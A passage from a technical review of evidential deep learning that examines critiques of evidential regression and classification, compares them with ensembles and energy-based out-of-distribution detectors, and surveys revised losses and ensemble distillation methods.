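$$u'_{\text{al}} = w = \sqrt{\frac{\beta(1 + \nu)}{\nu\alpha}}, \qquad u'_{\text{ep}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu}}$$

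The new aleatoric measure is the width, which the likelihood does determine. It is 3 metres for all three reports in the range example. The new epistemic measure is the ratio of the two original standard deviations, so it has no units. It still differs between the three reports, at 0.32, 1 and 3.16, because redefining the output does not add the information missing from the loss.

Meinert and colleagues then reran the original depth experiment with the scripts and 27,000 training images of Amini and colleagues. They discarded the most uncertain pixels first and checked how far the average error fell. The original epistemic score and the noise width w gave nearly the same result, while 1/√ν was less useful. The formula for the epistemic variance, w² multiplied by α/((α − 1)(1 + ν)), suggests why the first two were so close. When ν is small and α is steady, the epistemic score is a multiple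 of w.

A plain Gaussian network could also do much of what the evidential network did. After 26,000 training steps, its standard deviation was well calibrated. After 45,000, it was less well calibrated but better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Meinert and colleagues can only speculate about the reason, but in their simulations the network greatly overestimated the noise wherever it fitted the data badly.

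"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression" calls the method a heuristic and advises users to validate it carefully, but doesn't reject it. If high uncertainty only leads a system to discard a prediction and ask a human, the exact value matters less, and a score that needs no unfamiliar data in training can still be useful. This defence depends on the score ranking predictions well by how likely they are to be wrong.

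Not all later papers have adopted the new measures. *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), which estimates depth from cameras that record only changes in brightness, still uses the original epistemic formula for the variance of its predictions.

### Tests against ensembles and Bayesian networks

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, although their advantage shrinks when the individual networks are well calibrated. Comparisons with evidential regression give mixed results that depend heavily on what the researchers measured.

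Ensembles were better than evidential regression at estimating noise alone. Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, added known noise to a straight-line problem and to simulated galaxy images, at three levels and on either the input or the output. Their evidential method used the improvements of Meinert and colleagues, including the width as the aleatoric measure. Both methods' estimates rose with the noise, but the evidential estimate was consistent with the true value in only two of twelve experiments, compared with seven for a ten-network ensemble. It was usually too high when noise was low and too low otherwise. These were simple problems with constant Gaussian noise, which should have suited the evidential method.

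*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer et al., 2026) compared evidential regression with two other methods on particle physics calculations in which a fast network replaces a slow formula. One was a Bayesian neural network, which samples its weights from a learned distribution, and the other was a repulsive ensemble, which adds a term to keep its members different. The paper also tested replacing the regularizer with the constraint ν = 2α, which removes the surplus parameter. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and Lavin, 2021) had already allowed for the lost degree of freedom when it extended the method to several outputs at once.

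When Bahl and colleagues added noise to one narrow band of energies, the constraint worked clearly better than the regularizer. The evidential network found the band and estimated noise of 1% or 10% well, but it blurred the band's edges when the noise was 0.1% and misjudged the amount of noise when the band was very narrow. When the noise rose to a sharp peak, the repulsive ensemble followed it almost perfectly, while the evidential network followed it only roughly.

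The constraint makes the best outputs unique, but it doesn't make the epistemic estimate accurate. It sets ν equal to the degrees of freedom of the Student-t distribution, so the epistemic share depends on how heavy the tails of the errors are. If the noise is perfectly Gaussian, the best fit has infinitely many degrees of freedom and therefore zero epistemic uncertainty, however few examples there are.

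Bahl and colleagues also removed every training example within 40 GeV of a chosen energy, which is a direct test of epistemic uncertainty. The repulsive ensemble's epistemic estimate rose inside the gap and returned to normal outside it. The Bayesian network's estimate also rose inside the gap but stayed high elsewhere. Both of the evidential network's uncertainty estimates stayed flat across the gap, even though the paper's abstract lists evidential regression among the methods that identify missing data. Its predictions there were still good because the physical quantity changes slowly at those energies. Where the quantity changed quickly, the predictions could be badly wrong without either estimate rising.

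*Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports more reliable uncertainty from an evidential network than from an ensemble of five. But on the data sets where molecular properties vary smoothly, the evidential network's 90% intervals contained the true value only 41% to 81% of the time. The ensemble was also a weak baseline, because its members were trained on squared error and so lacked the variance output that the standard method includes to represent noise.

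For depth estimation, the results depend on the measure and the test images. All the networks in the table were trained on the same set of indoor scenes.

| Test images | Measure | Evidential network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes like the training data | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| Indoor scenes with added noise | Calibration error after rescaling (lower is better) | 0.061 | 0.184 |
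| Indoor scenes with added noise | Rank correlation of uncertainty with error (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Indoor scenes from another collection | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 3.51 | 1.33 |

The first row comes from Amini and colleagues. The noisy images come from *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), in which Choi, Kim and colleagues added a random amount of noise to each image and rescaled every method's uncertainty on separate data before testing. After rescaling, the evidential network's uncertainty was about right on average but hardly indicated which predictions were wrong. On measurements from a semiconductor factory, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and its error was −0.18, so it tended to be more certain where its errors were larger. The ensemble's correlation was only 0.12. Choi and colleagues were promoting a rival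 method, but their result still weakens the argument that evidential regression is a useful way to rank predictions.

The last row comes from *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026), which tested on 100 video sequences and measured energy on an embedded processor for robots. Estimating uncertainty took 30 millijoules per image for the evidential network and 1,857 for an ensemble of ten. A plain Gaussian network took 10 millijoules and had a negative log-likelihood of 4.10, worse than the evidential network's 3.51, though the margins of error overlap. The ensemble was better calibrated on one of two measures, and the evidential network was slightly better on the other.

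Sudhakar and colleagues then added a check on whether a network's depth predictions for the same surface agree across consecutive video frames. With that check, the evidential network scored 1.12 and the plain Gaussian network scored 1.11.

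## What the evidence score measures when it works

Meinert and colleagues accept evidential regression as a heuristic if its scores rank predictions usefully. Evidential classifiers often meet that condition. Shen and colleagues trained one by belief matching on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and its mutual information separated them from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 97.5. But they also proved that the score's value on familiar images depends on λ, the weight of the regularizer, and not on the amount of data. They explain both findings by arguing that an evidential network works much like an energy-based detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs without measuring epistemic uncertainty.

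### The evidence total as an energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) described that detector in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It takes the logits z₁ to z_K of an ordinary softmax classifier and computes the energy

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

Low energy indicates a familiar input. In a three-class model, raising every logit from 0 to 3.71 leaves the softmax output unchanged but lowers the energy from −1.10 to −4.81.

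Many evidential networks use the exponential of each logit as a Dirichlet parameter. The sum S of the parameters is then the sum inside the logarithm, so the energy is −ln S and vacuity is

$$u = \frac{K}{S} = K e^{E}$$

Vacuity rises whenever energy rises, so the two put any set of images in the same order and have the same AUROC. This also holds if the network adds 1 to each exponential, as the evidential classifier of Hofman and colleagues does. If vacuity detects unfamiliar images better than an ordinary classifier's energy, the improvement must therefore come from training, because the Dirichlet formula does not change the order. (Mutual information and differential entropy can order images slightly differently.)

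The training is similar too. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a classifier with cross-entropy plus two penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big]$$

Energy-based training penalises familiar images whose energy is above m_in and outliers, a supplied collection of unrelated images, whose energy is below m_out. Shen and colleagues point out that evidential training has almost the same aim. It moves S towards K + 1/λ on familiar images, which corresponds to an m_in of about ln λ. A flat Dirichlet distribution has S = K, which corresponds to an m_out of −ln K. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, m_in is about −9.2 and m_out is about −2.3.

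The correspondence is closest for prior networks, which also train on outliers. Belief matching and posterior networks have only the half of the objective that applies to familiar data. That half also differs slightly, because the energy penalty stops once the energy is low enough, while the evidential loss also penalises evidence above its target.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that when training includes outliers, the energy in a perfectly trained network is an average of m_in and m_out, weighted by the probability that the input came from the familiar images rather than the outliers. A similar calculation for the later version of prior networks shows that, if both halves of the loss have equal weight, the ideal total evidence is that probability divided by λ. At λ = 0.01, an image equally likely to come from either collection gets 50 units of evidence, regardless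 of the number of training images.

Evidence in such a network measures how familiar an input is relative to the particular outliers used in training. A vehicle classifier trained with only landscapes as outliers would learn to tell vehicles from landscapes, but its loss would not determine how much evidence the network assigns to an image of a boat.

### Near-zero vacuity in the right order

In an example from Liu and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gave a top softmax probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for an image of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. With the exponentials of the logits as Dirichlet parameters, the vacuities would be 0.00014 and 0.0082. Read as absolute values, both mean that the network has almost nothing left to learn, which is absurd for the house number because the classifier has no class for it. But the house number's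 vacuity is 59 times as high, so a threshold between the two values would flag it.

Detection also seems to call for a different choice of λ. Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with λ at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They tested the networks on house numbers, pictures of clothing, varied photographs from another dataset, and CIFAR-10 images altered by blurring, shuffling pixels or changing the contrast. Smaller values of λ always gave a better average AUROC. If the score measured epistemic uncertainty, a developer with few images would need a large λ, but the best setting for detection was the smallest, 0.0001, which gives a target vacuity of only 0.001.

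The energy formula may explain this. With ten classes, the distance between the target energy and the energy of a flat distribution is 0.7 at λ = 0.1 and 6.9 at λ = 0.0001. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but when the scores have to fit into a narrow range, small errors in the network's output can more easily put two images in the wrong order.

This rule may not hold for the 2018 classifier, whose penalty leaves out the evidence for the correct class. *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification* (2025) applied that design to jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. On one data set, penalty weights of 0.7 and 1.0 both gave a higher AUROC than ensembles, while on another the best weight was 0.1. The physicists chose the weights by accuracy and AUROC. This is a sensible way to tune a detector, but it gives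 the resulting vacuity no absolute meaning.

### A plain squared error does as well

If evidential networks are detectors, the details of the evidential loss shouldn't matter much, provided the replacement gives the parameters similar targets. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing it with a squared error on the logarithms of the parameters:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\ln \alpha_k - \ln(1 + y_k/\lambda)\big]^2$$

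Here y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. When λ is 0.0001, the network learns to output 9.21 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The loss contains no average over a Dirichlet distribution and no divergence term.

They retrained belief matching, prior networks and two kinds of posterior network with this loss. The retrained versions detected both unfamiliar and ambiguous images about as well as the originals.

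The two losses do differ on ambiguous images. If half the labels are truck and half are tank, the evidential loss is lowest when both parameters are 5,001, but the squared error is lowest when both are 100. With ten classes, vacuity would be 0.001 under the evidential loss and 0.048 under the squared error. Few CIFAR-10 images are that ambiguous, so the experiment hardly tests this difference. But it shows that an evidential network's success at detection is poor evidence for the Bayesian reasoning behind its loss.

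### What holds the evidence down

Neither loss limits the evidence assigned to inputs away from the training images unless the loss includes outliers. Shen and colleagues demonstrated this with three clusters of points on a plane. Belief matching could not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them with either loss. Prior networks, which were trained on outliers, and posterior networks, which estimate density, did better.

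On photographs, belief matching did well without either device, so something other than the loss must have kept the evidence low. A likely explanation is the familiarity hypothesis, which *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) credits to Dietterich and Guyer. It holds that a network recognises an unknown object mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The paper's experiments fit this hypothesis. Unfamiliar photographs were easier to detect when cropped, which breaks up their overall structure, than when shrunk, which preserves it.

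The hypothesis makes sense given the network's last layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of features plus a constant. If an image activates few of the learned features and the constants are small, every logit is near zero. Each exponential is then near 1, S is near K, and vacuity is near 1. Belief matching may have failed on points on a plane because a point has only two coordinates, with no texture or outline that could be missing.

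This protection is accidental, and it weakens when an unfamiliar object shares features with a known class. A boat with a boxy cabin and a flat deck may activate many of the features that a network uses to recognise trucks. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) adds that small weights in a trained network suppress features that don't help separate the known classes but would help recognise an unknown one. Putting that information back into the score improved recognition of unknown objects.

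Estimating density doesn't solve the problem if the features are poor. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with only two features per image so they could plot them. The density estimate worked as intended and gave high uncertainty in the empty parts of the plot, but the network had mapped the unfamiliar images onto the same region as the familiar ones, a failure known as feature collapse. The classification loss rewards only the features that separate the training classes, so a network may discard everything that makes a boat look different from a truck. Any score computed from the remaining features, including an ordinary classifier's energy, then can't separate the two.

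*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) compared vacuity with several other scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It found that center loss, a training term that draws the features of each class together, makes detection worse. The best score was a multi-scale version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes.

In some cases, nothing keeps the evidence low for unfamiliar inputs. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* tested classifiers of blood-cell images on three other kinds of medical image. The 2018 classifier had an average AUROC of 29.9, so it was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than about the blood cells. An ensemble of five networks also did poorly, averaging 51.7, about the same as guessing.

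### Outliers and batch normalization

Training on outliers lets the loss cover unfamiliar images directly, but it does not always make a network good at detecting them. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a prior network trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers reached an AUROC of only 72.6 on house numbers, while belief matching reached 97.5 without outliers. They traced part of the problem to batch normalization, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. They trained prior networks with two common architectures, with and without batch normalization, and detection was better without it.

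They do not explain the effect. One possibility is that familiar images and outliers have different statistics, so the averages that batch normalization stores during training fit neither group well. The finding helps explain why later papers got much worse results from prior networks than the original papers reported. Most large image networks use batch normalization, so a developer cannot assume that a published result will carry over to another architecture.

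Training with outlier images can still work. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18, an architecture that normally includes batch normalization, on photographs of diseased apple leaves. With the energy penalties and 1,600 outlier images, the model's AUROC was between 93.8 and 95.2 on collections of cars, textures and flowers, none of which was among the outliers. Accuracy on the leaves fell by about one point.

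### The defence as a heuristic

Other tasks besides detecting unfamiliar inputs also need only a ranking. Jürgens and colleagues also name robustness to adversarial attacks (inputs that someone has altered to cause an error) and active learning, in which a system chooses the next examples for people to label. They observe that most designers of evidential methods use the score for such tasks and do not try to interpret it further. Proofs that the absolute values are wrong do not refute this use. Shen and colleagues likewise conclude that evidential methods can serve as efficient detectors.

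Some users now openly adopt the method on these terms. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) predict which search results people will click. Their model multiplies the chance that a user looks at a position in the list by the chance that the item there attracts a click, and outputs a Beta distribution for each factor. They accept the critics' proofs and show that their training objective also favours a point mass. Citing Meinert and colleagues, they call the method a heuristic and say that combining early stopping with entropy regularization, which rewards wider distributions, can prevent a collapse to a point mass.

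Their results are encouraging but test that recipe only weakly. The main runs used no entropy term and lasted 1,500 epochs, though the model converged after about 100. It predicted clicks better than a version without distributions. When they added the entropy term, weights up to 0.001 lowered the model's confidence with little loss of accuracy, but a weight of 0.25 made the distributions too wide to be useful. They judged the widths partly by eye because there is no standard test.

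They also went further than the defence allows by reading the uncertainty in absolute terms. They used the model to predict how many clicks other ranking systems would receive, and treated the width of each distribution as a guide to the size of the possible error. Most of the distributions gave substantial probability to values near the true one, but a few were clearly in the wrong place.

The defence is limited even for ranking, because the designer's choices affect the order of the scores as well as their size. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, λ and batch normalization both changed the AUROC. Someone who uses the score only to rank inputs still has to show that the ranking works for their network and their kind of inputs.

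### The same scores from an ordinary classifier

If an evidential network is an energy-based detector, an ordinary classifier might do the same job without the special loss. The classifier's cross-entropy loss does not set a target for the energy, since adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of familiar images. A training step raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. If the step acted on the logits directly, it would lower the energy whenever the correct class already had more than half the probability.

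The table gives the AUROC of ordinary classifiers from Liu and colleagues (CIFAR-10) and Shah (apple leaves). The softmax score is the highest class probability.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax score | Energy | Energy after fine-tuning with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six collections | 90.9 | 91.9 | 98.9 |
| Apple leaves | Cars | 48.2 | 51.6 | 93.8 |
| Apple leaves | Textures | 77.5 | 77.7 | 94.2 |
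| Apple leaves | Flowers | 41.5 | 40.4 | 95.2 |

Without outliers, energy was only slightly better than the softmax score by this measure. Its advantage was larger when Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The energy score then wrongly accepted 33% of unfamiliar images, and the softmax score 51%. On apple leaves, both scores were close to guessing even for cars, which look nothing like leaves. ImageNet results fall in between. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average of 84.0 for energy, and 72.1 on the hardest collection.

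The largest logit can also be used alone, and *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls it a strong baseline. The three scores are closely related. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit and r is the log of the sum of $e^{z_k - z_{\max}}$ over all classes, the negative energy is $z_{\max}$ + r and the log of the softmax score is −r. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the best score depends on the architecture. Energy was best for MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, the softmax score for a version of ResNet-50, and the largest logit for a Swin Transformer.

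Comparing figures from different papers cannot show whether the evidential loss improves on these scores. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the 2018 evidential classifier scored 96.2 in the tests of Shen and colleagues but 81.1 in the results that *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) quotes. The ordinary classifier's energy scored 91.0 in the paper by Liu and colleagues, which is between those two results.

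Comparisons within one network are more informative, and they suggest that the evidence total adds little. In the results quoted in the 2024 paper, the 2018 classifier's aleatoric and epistemic scores detected house numbers about equally well, at 80.6 and 81.1 respectively. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, the figures were 81.0 and 80.6, in the same order. One reason may be that the design adds 1 to every parameter, so low evidence also flattens the class probabilities. With three classes, reducing the evidence from (8, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) lowers the top class's probability from 82% to 50%.

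*Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) reports a case where vacuity detected unfamiliar inputs less well than the top class probability did. The test used an evidential version of a language model that answers multiple-choice questions. The unfamiliar questions had five options, more than the familiar ones. Vacuity is K/S, so the extra option raised it directly, and its AUROC was 97.9. Removing the fifth option lowered vacuity's AUROC to 86.5 and the top class probability's from 96.1 to 91.4. This problem would not affect a vehicle classifier with a fixed list of classes, but it would affect a comparison between classifiers with different numbers of classes.

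*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared evidential, Bayesian and other methods on ImageNet. It found that none of them produced a pair of scores that measured aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately in practice.

An evidential loss could still make the energy depend less on which class the network predicts. *TriScore* (2026) points out that an ordinary classifier's energy partly reflects the predicted class because training leaves offsets in the logits of particular classes. The paper corrects this by subtracting each class's average logit on familiar images. An evidential loss with a penalty on the whole distribution has the same target total for every class, which might remove some of these offsets during training. A developer could test this with one extra training run, by training the same architecture once with each loss and comparing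 the energies on the same unfamiliar images.

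## Revised training objectives and distilled ensembles

Some researchers want evidential networks to do more than detect unfamiliar inputs, and have tried to repair their training. The criticisms so far suggest checking whether each repair makes the reported uncertainty shrink as training data accumulate, and whether a constant chosen by the designer still sets the size of that uncertainty. Most of the repairs revise the loss, but Shen and colleagues prefer to train many networks and then train one evidential network to imitate them.

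### A weaker prior

The 2018 classifier adds 1 to the evidence for each class, which amounts to K imaginary labels before any data arrive. With many classes, these labels can drown out the evidence. Given 100 classes, an image with 100 units of evidence for truck and none for anything else gets a truck probability of only 50.5% and a vacuity of 0.5. R-EDL, a variant by Chen, Gao and Xu, lets the designer choose the total number of imaginary labels, W:

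$$\alpha_k = e_k + \frac{W}{K}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{S}$$

With W = 2, the same evidence gives a truck probability of 98% and a vacuity of 0.02. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret W as how much the designer trusts the prior.

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* points out that R-EDL also removes the variance term from the squared error. That term directly favours narrow distributions, so removing it answers part of Bengs and colleagues' argument. But the remaining loss still puts some pressure on the model towards certainty. If every label for a kind of image is "truck", the prior still leaves a little probability for the other classes, and the error approaches zero only as the truck evidence goes to infinity.

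*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* introduces the successor, Re-EDL, which keeps the adjustable W and also drops the penalty on wrong classes. For an image whose labels are split evenly, the loss then depends only on the mean prediction, so equal amounts of evidence fit equally well whatever their size.

Liu and colleagues report that R-EDL reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.6% for the 2018 classifier. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy, fell from 0.129 to 0.053. These improvements concern the class probabilities. Neither loss makes vacuity track the number of relevant images, and W is another constant the designer must choose.

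### Restarting stalled learning

Pandey and colleagues addressed a different fault in December 2025. They had traced the poor accuracy of some evidential networks to training images to which the network assigns no evidence and from which it therefore learns nothing. This happens because the training signal for a logit is multiplied by the slope of the activation function that turns logits into evidence, and that slope approaches zero as the evidence does.

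If a three-class network outputs a logit of −5 for every class and uses the exponential as its activation, each class gets 0.007 units of evidence. With the logarithmic loss ln S − ln α_y, the gradient on the correct logit is −0.0045. An ordinary softmax classifier with the same logits would get −0.67, which is about 150 times as strong. With ReLU instead of the exponential, the evidential gradient is exactly zero. The 2018 penalty can't strengthen the evidential gradient in either case, because it only reduces evidence for wrong classes.

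Pandey and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a ReLU network on just four handwritten digits. Accuracy rose to 50% and stayed there, because the network gave two of the digits zero evidence and stopped learning from them. The proposed cure is an extra term that acts on the logit z_y of the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cor}} = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{K}{S}\, z_y & \text{if } z_y < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

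The weight K/S is the vacuity, treated as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example above, the term adds −0.99 to the gradient on the correct logit. The term weakens as evidence grows and vanishes once the logit is positive. The paper pairs it with a new activation function that is exponential for negative logits and z + 1 for positive ones. This keeps the larger slope of the exponential at low evidence without making evidence grow exponentially at high logits.

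This addresses the complaint about accuracy but not the complaints about uncertainty. Pandey and colleagues describe their work as a study of training dynamics, separate from the question of whether evidential uncertainty is reliable. Once the correct logit turns positive, training reverts to the usual evidential loss and all its properties, including a hand-chosen weight on the penalty for wrong classes. The extra term also pushes just as hard for a kind of image that appears once in the training set as for one that appears thousands of times.

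### Penalising evidence for every class

Two papers from May 2026 give the loss a firmer Bayesian derivation. Both extend the penalty to the whole Dirichlet distribution, so evidence for the correct class is also limited.

*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* calls its method VI-EDL. The loss is the 2018 squared error plus β times the divergence from a flat distribution. VI-EDL also replaces the last layer of the network with

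$$e_k = \ln\!\Big(1 + \exp\big[\gamma\,(\cos(h, r_k) - m)\big]\Big)$$

where h is the vector of features that the network extracts from the image, r_k is a learned prototype for class k, and γ and m are learned numbers. The cosine depends on the direction of h and not on its length. In an ordinary last layer, an image that produces unusually large feature values can get a lot of evidence whatever it shows. Here, doubling every feature value changes nothing. The evidence for a class can never exceed the value at a cosine of 1, although training can move that cap by changing γ and m.

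The paper's tests on CIFAR-10 support both changes. With neither the penalty nor the cosine layer, the network reached 66.9% accuracy. The penalty alone raised this to 73.9%, the cosine layer alone to 80.3%, and the two together to 92.3%. The 66.9% baseline was weak, though, since the 2018 classifier with its original penalty scored 82.0% in the same paper.

VI-EDL keeps the rule α = e + 1 and offers a proof that this choice is optimal. The proof gives an upper bound on the loss for new data, and the bound grows with the total prior weight. But the paper requires every prior parameter to be at least 1, so the optimum of 1 is just the smallest value allowed. Without that restriction, smaller priors, such as the W = 2 in the example above, would give a lower bound. A bound on the loss also doesn't show that the reported uncertainty has the right size.

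Liu and colleagues call their method GEDL. It uses the averaged cross-entropy in place of squared error, and replaces two of the fixed constants with formulas. Writing E for the total evidence, the prior weight is

$$W = \frac{K + C_W K E}{1 + K E}, \qquad C_W = 0.5$$

With ten classes, W is 10 when there is no evidence, 1.36 at one unit and close to 0.5 when there is a lot. The prior dominates an image with no evidence and almost disappears otherwise. The other formula sets τ, which is 1/λ:

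$$\tau_t = \frac{C_\tau}{\sum_{i \le t} \mathbb{E}[S(x_i)]}, \qquad C_\tau = 100$$

The sum accumulates the average Dirichlet total S over the training so far, so τ falls and the penalty gets stronger as training goes on. Liu and colleagues interpret τ as controlling an effective sample size, but τ doesn't grow with the data set, and their implementation keeps it at 1 or above. With ten classes, S is at least 2.35, so τ reaches this floor no later than epoch 43 of 200. From then on λ is 1, a value chosen to match earlier evidential methods.

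The next table gives the output that minimises each loss for a ten-class classifier when the image certainly shows a truck. The values are new calculations from the published formulas and ignore the cap in VI-EDL's last layer.

| Method | Setting | Sum of parameters S | Vacuity | Probability of truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-EDL | β = 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.97 | 13% |
| VI-EDL | β = 0.1 | 15.7 | 0.64 | 41% |
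| GEDL | τ at its floor of 1 | 2.4 | 0.58 | 48% |

The number of training images doesn't affect any of these rows. Both methods limit the evidence to a level set by β or by the floor on τ, as one would expect from the theorem of Shen and colleagues. Real networks don't reach these ideal values exactly, but their vacuity on familiar images can still be high. On ordinary driving scenes, average vacuity was 0.41 for VI-EDL and 0.23 for Re-EDL, so the two would need different handoff thresholds.

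The published results are good but uneven. GEDL reached 90.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as R-EDL. Liu and colleagues measured detection of unfamiliar images by the area under the precision–recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, GEDL's vacuity scored 92.6 and R-EDL's 85.0, but GEDL's score had a standard deviation of 6.0 between runs. When they came from CIFAR-100, R-EDL scored higher, at 87.7 to GEDL's 85.4.

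Liu and colleagues accept the critics' main finding that evidential uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data, but they argue that this uncertainty measures "distributional" uncertainty, the third kind that Malinin and Gales proposed. They show that vacuity rises and falls with mutual information and with the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, while the disagreement of an ensemble follows a different pattern. The agreement among the first three scores is nearly automatic, because all of them come from the same Dirichlet parameters, and they prove that mutual information approaches (K − 1)/(2S) as evidence grows. The contrast with the ensemble is more informative and suggests that vacuity is not a low-compute substitute for ensemble disagreement.

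### Losses evaluated at the mean

The third paper from May 2026 simplifies the loss. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* replaces the average loss over the Dirichlet distribution with the loss of its mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}[\ell(p, y)] \;\approx\; \ell\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{S},\, y\right)$$

For smooth losses such as squared error, the paper proves that the gap between the two sides shrinks at least as fast as 1/(S + 1). Cross-entropy has a similar guarantee, provided the probability of the labelled class stays above a fixed minimum. If the parameters are the exponentials of the logits, the simplified loss is ordinary softmax cross-entropy, so the softmax classifier is a special case.

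The proof also shows how little the original loss depends on the amount of evidence. For squared error, the original and simplified losses differ by the variance term. Dropping this term hardly affects accuracy, but it was the only part of the unpenalised loss that depended on the spread separately from the mean. The simplified loss is computed on the mean prediction, and Jürgens and colleagues proved that such a loss leaves the epistemic uncertainty undetermined. The paper's description of the scale of the evidence as a separate degree of freedom amounts to the same point.

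Its experiment used a small speech network that recognises 30 spoken words. The researchers withheld the most uncertain predictions until 99.9% of the remaining ones were correct, then calculated those correct predictions as a share of all test clips. A better uncertainty score gives a larger share. In the table, "entropy" refers to the entropy of the mean prediction.

| Training | Share left using entropy | Share left using vacuity |
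|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Softmax with penalty | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Evidential cross-entropy without penalty | 75.6% | 47.1% |
| Evidential cross-entropy with penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Without a penalty, vacuity was a poor guide to errors, and averaging over the Dirichlet distribution did not help. Adding the penalty made vacuity a much better guide, but no version of it matched the entropy of a plain softmax classifier. The figures vary a lot between runs, and one result doesn't fit the pattern, because vacuity from the network trained with the simplified evidential loss and 1 added to the evidence left 83.6%, although the paper lists no penalty for that loss. All the test clips resembled the training data, so the results don't show how well these measures work on unfamiliar inputs.

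The simplified loss is therefore no improvement for either question. Nothing ties the amount of evidence to the amount of data unless a penalty is added, and the scale then depends again on a weight that the designer picks.

### Distilling many networks into one

Shen and colleagues argue that no adjustment of this kind can work, because all these methods train a single set of weights and treat it as certain. Epistemic uncertainty should reflect that the same data could have produced other networks. An evidential network trained alone has no information about those other networks, so its loss has to use an artificial target instead. Shen and colleagues propose training the other networks and using their predictions as the target.

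The general method is ensemble distribution distillation, an existing technique known as EnD². It has two stages.

1. Train a deep ensemble of M ordinary classifiers with cross-entropy. They are the teachers.
2. Run every training image x_i through all M teachers and record the class probabilities p_ij from each teacher j. Then train one evidential network, the student, so that its Dirichlet distribution makes these recorded probabilities as likely as possible:

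$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \mathrm{Dir}\big(p_{ij} \mid \alpha_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

No label appears in the student's loss, so the impossibility result for losses on single labels does not apply.

Suppose five teachers each classify images into two classes. On one image, the teachers give truck probabilities of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%. The best-fitting Dirichlet distribution has S of about 41 and a vacuity of 0.05. On another image, they give 30%, 60%, 80%, 85% and 95%. Both averages are 70%, but the best fit for the second image has S of about 3.6 and a vacuity of 0.55. The teachers' disagreement now determines the amount of evidence, and the loss contains no λ.

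Shen and colleagues also used temperature annealing, softening the teachers' probabilities with a temperature that fell from 5 to 1 over the first 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, or 60 on CIFAR-100. They describe this as essential for smooth training. The likely reason is that well-trained teachers give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, where the logarithm of a Dirichlet density can be extreme.

The teachers can also come from a single network. A method called S2D trains one network with dropout and records 100 predictions per image. This avoids training several networks, but the variation among the predictions comes from dropout alone.

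### Varying the training data

An ensemble varies the starting weights and data order, but the training data could also have been different. Shen and colleagues therefore proposed a version called Bootstrap Distillation that also varies the training data. They drew 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training images, trained one classifier on each, and distilled the 100 classifiers into one evidential network. The subsets stand in for the fresh training sets in the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues.

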